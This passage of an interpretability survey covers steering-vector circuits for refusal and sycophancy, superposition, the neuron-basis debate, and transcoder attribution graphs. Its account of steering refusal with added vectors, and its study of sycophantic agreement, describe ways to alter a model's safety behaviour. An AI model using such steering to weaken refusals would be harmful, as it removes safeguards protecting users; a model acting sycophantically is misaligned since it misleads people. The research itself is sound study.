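For refusal of harmful requests, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found small circuits on both sides of the cut:

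| Circuit | Edges | Share of possible edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 0.27% | 98.8% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 4.1% | 87.1% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (largest tested for the layer-20 direction) | 14,656 | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Sycophancy, transmission | 2,998 | 4.3% | 91.6% |

Both reconstruction circuits in the table consist of complete paths from the input. The refusal coordinate also did much better in the restoration test. After the researchers disabled a set of reconstruction edges, restoring that one number at each prompt token recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal.

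Splitting the search at the refusal direction also made it more efficient. A two-part circuit with 10,699 edges reached 85.6% faithfulness, while a direct circuit of the same size reached 71.1%. The first connected direct circuit with comparable faithfulness needed 21,605 edges. But the two-part circuit passed the whole state across the split, so this result doesn't show that the coordinate alone is enough.

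The corrupted run in that experiment came from an artificial edit to the refusal direction itself, not from a harmless request. The 699 edges can recover the coordinate after that edit, but this doesn't show that the model builds its refusal direction with them. A search based on real requests might find a much broader circuit, as it did for sycophancy. The researchers also warn against comparing edge counts between experiments with different starting points or targets.

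### What attention heads copy from an added vector

Cheng and colleagues looked more closely at how steering's effect passes through later layers, using refusal steering in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. About a tenth of the edges from the steering layer onward (900 of 8,790 in Gemma) were enough for 85% faithfulness.

The vectors compared in the two smaller models were made in three ways, one by averaging states and two by training. They pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of their edges. Each vector kept most of its effect when restricted to a circuit found for another vector, but less than 10% when restricted to a random circuit twice as large.

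One likely reason is that later components respond to only part of each vector. Cheng and colleagues could set most of a vector's entries to zero with little loss, and the entries that mattered overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors changed behavior in the same way. So a vector's effect on behavior is poor evidence of what its exact direction represents.

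Cheng and colleagues compared vectors inserted at the same layer, and the agreement may not extend to different layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains, but when the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made replies begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain. Vectors at earlier layers changed the final state in a different direction.

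Cheng and colleagues steered the models while holding every attention weight at its unsteered value, to separate a vector's effect on where heads attend from its effect on what they copy. This reduced steering success by only 8.83% on average. Holding fixed what the heads copied reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced it by 45%. Sinii and colleagues found a similar pattern for their vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector worked through one head's values, the MLP and the unembedding, and feeding it to any single head's queries or keys made little difference.

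Simple algebra explains part of this. Leave out normalization and position encoding, and let $W = W_Q^\top W_K$. When the same vector $v$ is present at every position, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ becomes

$$(h_t + v)^\top W (h_s + v) = h_t^\top W h_s + h_t^\top W v + v^\top W h_s + v^\top W v .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $s$, so they cancel in the softmax, and only the third term can change where the head attends. But a naturally occurring state, such as "spider" at the token "webs", is present at one position, so the second term would raise or lower attention to that position. The 8.83% figure is therefore weak evidence about natural states. In GPT-2's Alice-and-Bob circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where later heads attend.

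Cheng and colleagues also worked out exactly what a head copies from an added vector. If $r_s$ is the normalization divisor at position $s$, $\gamma$ the learned rescaling and $\alpha$ the steering strength, the head's output is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, \frac{\gamma \odot h_s}{r_s} \;+\; c_t\, W_O W_V (\gamma \odot v), \qquad c_t = \alpha \sum_{s \le t} \frac{A_{t,s}}{r_s}.$$

The vector $W_O W_V(\gamma \odot v)$ is the head's steering value vector. It depends only on the model's weights and $v$, while the prompt affects its strength, $c_t$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and there are two positions with divisors 2 and 4. If the head's attention weights on them are 0.7 and 0.3, then $c_t$ is $0.35 + 0.075 = 0.425$. If the attention weights change to 0.2 and 0.8, $c_t$ falls to 0.3, but the steering value vector's direction stays the same. If $v$ is added at only one position, the sum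 has a single term, so the head copies nothing from $v$ unless it attends to that position.

This term covers only what the head takes directly from the added vector, while the states $h_s$ also contain earlier components' responses to the steering. Still, removing just the steering value vectors reduced the success of steering by 47%, about three quarters of the loss from holding fixed everything the heads copied.

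The decomposition can reveal content that isn't visible in the original vector. Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens, which ranks vocabulary words by how well they match a vector, to one of the trained vectors in Gemma. The top words included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", which have no obvious connection to refusal. But for the steering value vector of an important head in layer 16, they got "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". A later component can evidently convert a direction that matches no sensible word into one that does.

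The results vary from head to head, though. The researchers chose which words to display from each head's top 20. For one layer-17 head, the full list includes "never" and "malignant" alongside "ciudad" and "jButton". Someone who didn't already know what the vector does would probably not guess "refusal" from that list. For a state whose purpose is unknown, the method provides one clue to test per head.

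### Whether the model normally uses the same route

A transmission circuit shows how an inserted vector can reach the output, but the model may use a different route when it produces the behavior by itself. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar gap between adding and removing directions for sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it. They used instructions to produce three kinds of agreement. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the shift toward approval-seeking agreement, 86% for warm agreement and 40% for conflict-avoiding agreement. Removing the same directions from the instructed runs had less than 7% of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero.

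These percentages have different baselines. Setting a whole layer to zero is a drastic change, so a figure below 7% doesn't mean that 93% of the sycophancy remained. But the low figure suggests that a few directions can be enough to produce a behavior without being necessary for it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that an inserted vector can affect the output through a route that is inactive in normal runs. Suppose a state has two entries. The first differs between two prompts, but no later component reads it. The second is always zero in normal runs, but later components add three times its value to the logit difference. The difference between the two prompts' states is (2, 0), so copying the whole state from one prompt to the other doesn't change the output. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds (1, 1) to the state, which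 makes the second entry 1 and raises the logit difference by 3. The direction therefore seems to control the answer, although its effect comes through an entry that is inactive in normal runs.

The part of the difference left out of this copy is (1, −1), which would lower the logit difference by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that this holds generally for small changes: the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if a part of a state has a larger effect than the whole state, the rest must push the other way. (The sycophancy replacements roughly fit this rule, since 29.7% and 48.5% add up to 78.2%, close to the 80.8% for the whole state.)

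Tanyel and Ayvaz then measured how often this happens with distributed alignment search, or DAS, which trains a direction so that copying the state along it from another prompt gives that prompt's answer. Across six small models, copying along the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region. The difference was usually modest, but at one verb in a movie review, copying the whole state had 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while copying along the trained direction had 86%. Nearly all of that difference disappeared when they held attention fixed. The difference also mostly disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead of the other prompt's answer.

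Directions made by subtracting averages usually had effects close to those of the whole state, which is reassuring about Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's vectors. But researchers can apply a vector at any strength, however they made it. In one comparison, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu shifted their sycophancy coordinates by twice the natural difference between the two instructions.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push states outside their normal range. They call this harmless when later layers ignore the difference and "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for pernicious cases in unmodified models with up to 7 billion parameters. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended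 on neurons being outside their normal range. But the test covered only MLP neurons at the final position, not attention. When they planted hidden pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range, the test caught at most 2.6% of cases. Hidden pathways that depend on out-of-range MLP neurons at the final position therefore seem rare, but other kinds could be common.

Comparing an inserted vector with the model's own states is a more direct check. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) did this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* for vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They first scrambled the examples in the prompts, which made the task unclear. As a reference, they took the states from a correct prompt and patched them in at the last token, at the chosen layer and every later one.

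| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength steering vector | 54% of the reference effect | 82% |
| The model's own state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change. They worked, but evidently not by recreating the state the model normally has at that point. The information the model normally uses may be at other tokens or enter at later layers. Shih and colleagues tested only one task per model and chose tasks on which steering worked well, so the result doesn't show how common this mismatch is.

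They also built a case in which the model did compute from an edited state. They trained a Qwen model on a puzzle with eight possible states, in which it writes the current state after each move. They then changed the internal representation of one written state, without changing the text, and checked what the model wrote after the next move. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit were a vector that simply favored one answer.

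The same kind of test would work for the spider prompt. After replacing "spider" with "ant" in the state, one could ask which class the animal belongs to instead of how many legs it has. If later components use the state as a representation of the animal, the answer should change from "arachnid" to "insect" without further adjustment to the vector.

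## Why are intermediate states hard to read, and what does tracing lose?

A researcher would have reason to ask whether the animal is an arachnid or an insect only if they already suspected that the state stands for an animal. A researcher with an unlabeled vector could measure its effect on "8" very precisely and still not know what to ask next.

Researchers have tried to label vectors by noting what each entry, or each neuron that reads the vector, responds to. They found that many neurons respond to things with no apparent connection. A well-known one, in an image model, fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, from an image classifier, that fired on lipstick and wild boars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Language models have them too, and *NeuronScope* (2026) argues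 that forcing a single description on them produces vague generalizations.

### The superposition hypothesis

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. (A feature here is a direction that tends to stand for one concept.) Suppose a model has two numbers in which to store three features. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

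$$a = (1,\, 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\, -0.87).$$

A later component can check for each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction. If only $a$ is present, the component gets 1 for $a$ and −0.5 for each of the others, and it can ignore the negative values. If $a$ and $b$ are both present, the state is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the component gets only 0.5 for each. If all three are present, they cancel and the state is zero.

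The scheme therefore depends on features rarely occurring together, and on the model tolerating some error when they do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and a space that large contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so any two features can interfere much less than in this example.

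Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In the example, the first entry of the vector changes with all three features and the second changes with two. But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features that the network represents nonlinearly, and representations built by composition, without separate features.

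In the simplest of these, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two dimensions without interference, yet each entry responds to both. New axes would separate them completely, whereas no choice of two axes could separate the three features above. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They add that methods for extracting features can find interpretable ones even without superposition, so the success of these methods doesn't settle whether superposition occurs.

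### Why a middle-layer state need not resemble a word

The architecture gives the entries of the residual stream no special status. Let $R$ be any rotation. Apply $R$ to everything that the embedding and the components write to the stream, and apply the reverse rotation, $R^\top$, wherever a component reads it. Each component then receives exactly what it did before:

$$(W_{\text{read}} R^\top)(R h) = W_{\text{read}}\, h .$$

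Normalization by the root mean square doesn't interfere with the rotation once the learned rescaling has been moved into the matrices that read the stream, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The rotated model gives the same logits on every prompt, but every entry of every state has a different value, so there is no reason to expect any single entry, such as entry 812, to mean anything by itself.

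The same freedom explains why a middle-layer state may not resemble any word. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding matrix. The heads and MLPs that read a "spider" state at layer 10, for example, don't need it to point toward the token "spider". The logit lens nevertheless applies the unembedding matrix directly to states from any layer. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), its readings are useful close to the output but often wrong in earlier layers.

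Some intermediate states may not correspond to any word. In GPT-2's Alice-and-Bob circuit, much of the signal that reaches the name movers is a position in the text, and no token means "the second name in this sentence". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites vectors that reliably steer a model toward a task but don't decode into words. It also reports a concept that has no matching token in the middle layers and becomes readable as a token only in the final layers.

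Unlike the entries of the residual stream, neurons inside an MLP each pass through an activation function separately. For example, a function that sets negative entries to zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we describe the same vector using axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1), its coordinates are 0 and 1.41, and the function leaves it unchanged. Because the choice of axes affects the result, training can favor lining up useful quantities with individual neurons. This is why researchers argue about whether neurons are readable, but seldom about whether entries of the residual stream are.

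### One effect, two accounts

The choice of axes also changes the explanation that a trace gives. Suppose a state is (3, 3), and that each unit of its first entry raises the logit difference by 1 while each unit of its second lowers it by 1. The direct contribution is the sum of the products:

| Axes | State | Effect per unit | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | +3 and −3 | 0 |
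| Turned by 45 degrees | (4.24, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

In the original axes, the state seems to hold strong evidence for the answer and equally strong evidence against it. In the rotated axes, it holds a single quantity that doesn't affect the answer. The total contribution to the answer is zero in both, and we can't use the arithmetic to choose between the two descriptions.

Any particular experiment also gives the same result in both descriptions. Setting the first original entry to zero changes the state to (0, 3), which is (2.12, −2.12) in the turned axes, and the logit difference falls by 3. But a researcher who only removed one coordinate at a time in the turned axes would never run this experiment and would see no effect from either removal.

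Facts about the model can make one account more useful than the other. If one head writes the first entry and another writes the second, removing either head has a large effect, and the original axes show why. If a single head always writes equal amounts of both, the opposing parts never occur separately, and the turned axes describe the model more simply. The same caution applies when researchers split a component's effect by meaning. He and colleagues' features for "verify" and "assume" made large opposing contributions to a small total, but other features could have given a quite different split.

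### What patching can and cannot establish without a meaning

Researchers can patch a whole state without being able to read it and still learn whether it matters for an answer, at which layer and token, and which heads and MLPs carry its effect. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, for example, found the 2,998 edges that transmit their sycophancy vector by comparing logits, without interpreting what passed along those edges.

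The first difficulty is choosing what to patch in. The state at "webs" might represent the spider or the number eight. Patching in a state from a prompt about an ant would change the answer to "6" in both cases. Patching in a state from a prompt about a scorpion, which also has eight legs, would leave the answer at "8" in both cases. Someone who didn't know what the state represented might then wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. A better experiment would patch the scorpion state into a prompt asking whether the animal has a sting, where the answer should change only if the state represents the animal. Someone could run this experiment by chance, but they would need a guess about the state's meaning to know that the experiment is informative.

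If we don't know what the parts of a state mean, we also can't divide an effect among the things the state represents. Suppose replacing the whole vector at "webs" lowers the logit difference by 3. To attribute some of that drop to the animal, we need to choose a direction that represents the animal, and the previous example shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

A direction's known effect may not hold when its strength changes or when it is combined with another direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how much of it is added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task. These results contradict the common assumptions that more of a direction means more of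 the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often a model's own states do. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but sees no reason to consider vectors made by averaging states more natural than trained ones. For tracing, the result means that a label such as "sentiment" holds only for the strengths and combinations that someone has tested.

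Tracing also leaves it hard to predict the model's behavior on new prompts. Patching results cover only the prompts in the experiment. One can extrapolate to similar prompts, but without knowing what the state represents, it's hard to tell which prompts are similar in the way that matters. If the state represents a spider, it should also affect answers about the number of eyes or the class of animal, but if it represents a memorized link between "legs", "webs" and "8", it shouldn't. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that any explanation of what a state represents should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt would.

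### Were neurons ever unreadable?

Readable units are therefore very valuable for tracing. For several years, most researchers assumed that neurons were not readable, so they trained second models, including the transcoders that replace MLPs, to find features instead. In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged that assumption.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence. Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague found the circuit in 2019 and thought it stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

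InceptionV1's last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts more. This is evidence against the idea that lack of space forces networks to mix unrelated concepts.

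On this account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions often started with one and then acquired related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its inputs would look arbitrary to someone who examined it only at the end of training.

The essay's figures for language models refer to "poles", which come from the way MLPs work in most current models. Each neuron reads the stream along two directions and adds

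$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}},$$

where $x$ is the normalized stream and Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate reads 2 and the other direction reads −3, the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Each neuron can thus push in two opposite directions, and Cammarata counts these as two poles.

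In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata's essay cites far lower scores from 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The comparison is loose because the models, tools and definition of "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one defines a single job and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

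### Goodfire's neuron study

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers listed three findings that would have counted against neurons: that they rarely play identifiable roles, that no short description covers what activates them strongly, and that descriptions can't predict when they fire.

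They first kept only the strongest activations for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3% of its range. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect, though some were polysemantic.

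Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used them to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what was restorable.
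- A model used them to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most internet text, but it wouldn't show whether the neuron distinguishes Colorado from Utah. Writing new text that activates the neuron is a harder test because the description has to hold for text other than the examples that produced it. The simulation is the most relevant to tracing because it measures the neuron's effect on the rest of the model, but it leaves out weak activations.

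Those may matter more than one would expect from the 92.2%. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues left one part of each MLP layer untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and about 6 times. Larger models are therefore sparser in proportion, yet a full account of what one does at a single token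 would involve more neurons.

A trace of one answer needs far fewer, because most of what a model does at a token is unrelated to the behavior under study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits of about 100 neurons by estimating each neuron's effect from gradients. They also studied a two-step task much like the spider prompt, with prompts that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break activations into features.

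### The Anthropic Fellows study

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's Fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work studied what makes it fire. They used the Jacobian lens, which describes a vector by the words it makes the model more likely to say. They checked their conclusions by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

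In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 contributes the token "John" both when it fires for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it fires for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

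This figure counts cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. It also concerns a narrower question than the older studies did. The label "adds John" is enough to explain why the model outputs "John", but it can't be used to tell whether the model was representing a Gospel or a piece of software, which is usually the purpose of tracing an intermediate state. The measure also depends on a lens that outputs words, so it may miss content that doesn't correspond to any word.

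The researchers also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the residual stream's coordinates are more stable in practice than the architecture requires. Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

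### What would settle the dispute

Some recent evidence still favors the older view. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several kinds of language model and found that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently responded to others. Different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. If so, keeping only a neuron's strongest activations could make it appear to have one meaning, because this discards the ranges in which it has others. Anthropic's researchers also still treat neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published three months before the Fellows study.

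*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result is harder to apply to language models because it comes from AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and Cammarata argues that early architectures were unusually messy. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found clear examples of neurons for a single feature and of neurons that fire on many unrelated sequences of words.

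Both sides could also be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A method for breaking MLPs into parts also found fewer active parts than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if neurons were storing extra features.

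This would help with tracing because a researcher could describe the "spider" state by the neurons that respond to it and what they add to the stream, even though its individual entries would remain unreadable. It would not help with attention. An attention head copies from the stream using only matrices, so the step that carries "spider" from "webs" to the end of the prompt has no neurons to label.

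Researchers who favor neurons need to show that their descriptions predict what happens on unfamiliar prompts. testingthewaters suggests gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The descriptions should also clearly outperform descriptions of random directions, a baseline that Tigges and colleagues include. Untrained networks would be another useful control, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for those. The 90% estimate needs independent labeling, which inneratom-ai has announced. A small average rise in prediction error doesn't guarantee that weak activations are unimportant for a given answer, so anyone who drops them from a trace should check that the logit difference remains.

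Supporters of superposition need more evidence than neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, because many of those neurons can be explained by a shared output or by one job that gradually extended to new inputs. The most direct evidence would be a circuit in a trained language model where a group of neurons jointly stores an unrelated feature and a later component reads it back. Failing that, supporters could show that predictions based on learned features are right about new interventions where predictions based on neuron descriptions are wrong. On the spider prompt, for example, both sides could name the units that represent the animal and predict how changing them would affect answers about legs, eyes and class before running the patches.

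## Can tracing run through learned features instead?

The main alternative to tracing through neurons is tracing through the features of a second, trained model. A trace can then run from a "spider" feature to an "eight" feature instead of between unlabeled vectors. However, the second model may not work the way the original does.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

The simplest such model is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes a state $x$ and computes

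$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f .$$

Each entry of the list $f$ gives the strength of one feature, and $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while penalizing active features, so only a few entries are nonzero for any one state. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. For example, an SAE might describe the state at "webs" as 3 times a "spider" direction plus 1 times a "plural noun" direction, with a small unexplained remainder.

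An SAE describes a state but not how the model computes the next state from it. If a "spider" feature goes into an MLP and an "eight" feature comes out, the path between them still runs through thousands of neurons, and how each neuron responds to "spider" depends on the rest of the state.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, so its features take the place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers:

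| Second model | What a feature reads | What it writes to | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One state | The same state | The state itself |
| Transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at its own layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | Every MLP's output |

In symbols, the features at layer $\ell$ and the predicted MLP output there are

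$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k ,$$

where JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

The cross-layer design shortens traces, which otherwise grow long because consecutive layers often strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented all of them with features in layer 1.

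### How freezing makes the effects linear

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. The softmax that sets attention weights and the normalization steps still make the effect of one feature on the next nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues remove both nonlinearities for one prompt at a time by running the original model, saving its attention weights and normalization divisors, and holding them at those values. They also add back the difference between each MLP's actual output on that prompt and the transcoder's prediction.

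The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same logits as the original model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds one from single-layer transcoders, points out that the match holds only for the given prompt, because the error corrections are specific to it.

Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now linear, so each feature has a well-defined effect on each later one. An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

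$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\; e_t .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector the target reads with. The matrix $J_\ell$ sums all the frozen routes from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer, whether they go through attention heads or directly along the residual stream.

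Suppose a "spider" feature at "webs" has activation 2 and writes (1, 0). A head at the last token attends to "webs" with weight 0.5, the divisor there is 2, and the head's output-value matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 3). A later feature reads along (0, 1), so the edge is $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 / 2 = 1.5$. If the later feature's other incoming edges add up to 0.7, its total input is 2.2. With a threshold of 1, the feature is active, but it would be inactive without "spider". The edges into a feature always add up exactly to its input, but not to its output, because of the threshold.

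A full graph is too large to read. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

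For example, if "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a score of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes about 90% of them and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. Because the score uses absolute values, it measures how much a node matters but not whether it helps or hurts the answer.

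### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The best-known graph is from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, and gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Like the spider prompt, this prompt has an unstated middle step. The model correctly answered "Austin".

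The researchers labeled each important feature by looking at texts that activate it, then manually grouped features with similar roles. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which make the model name a capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas", which suggests that the model takes the two steps and also has a more direct association.

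To test this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

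They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features. The researchers held the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer during each intervention, so some of the effects on features before that layer had to match the graph, but the changed answers did not. The researchers also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Still, the swap shows only that the "California" features can lead to "Sacramento". As with the spider, a different question about the state would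 test the middle step better.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas example from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

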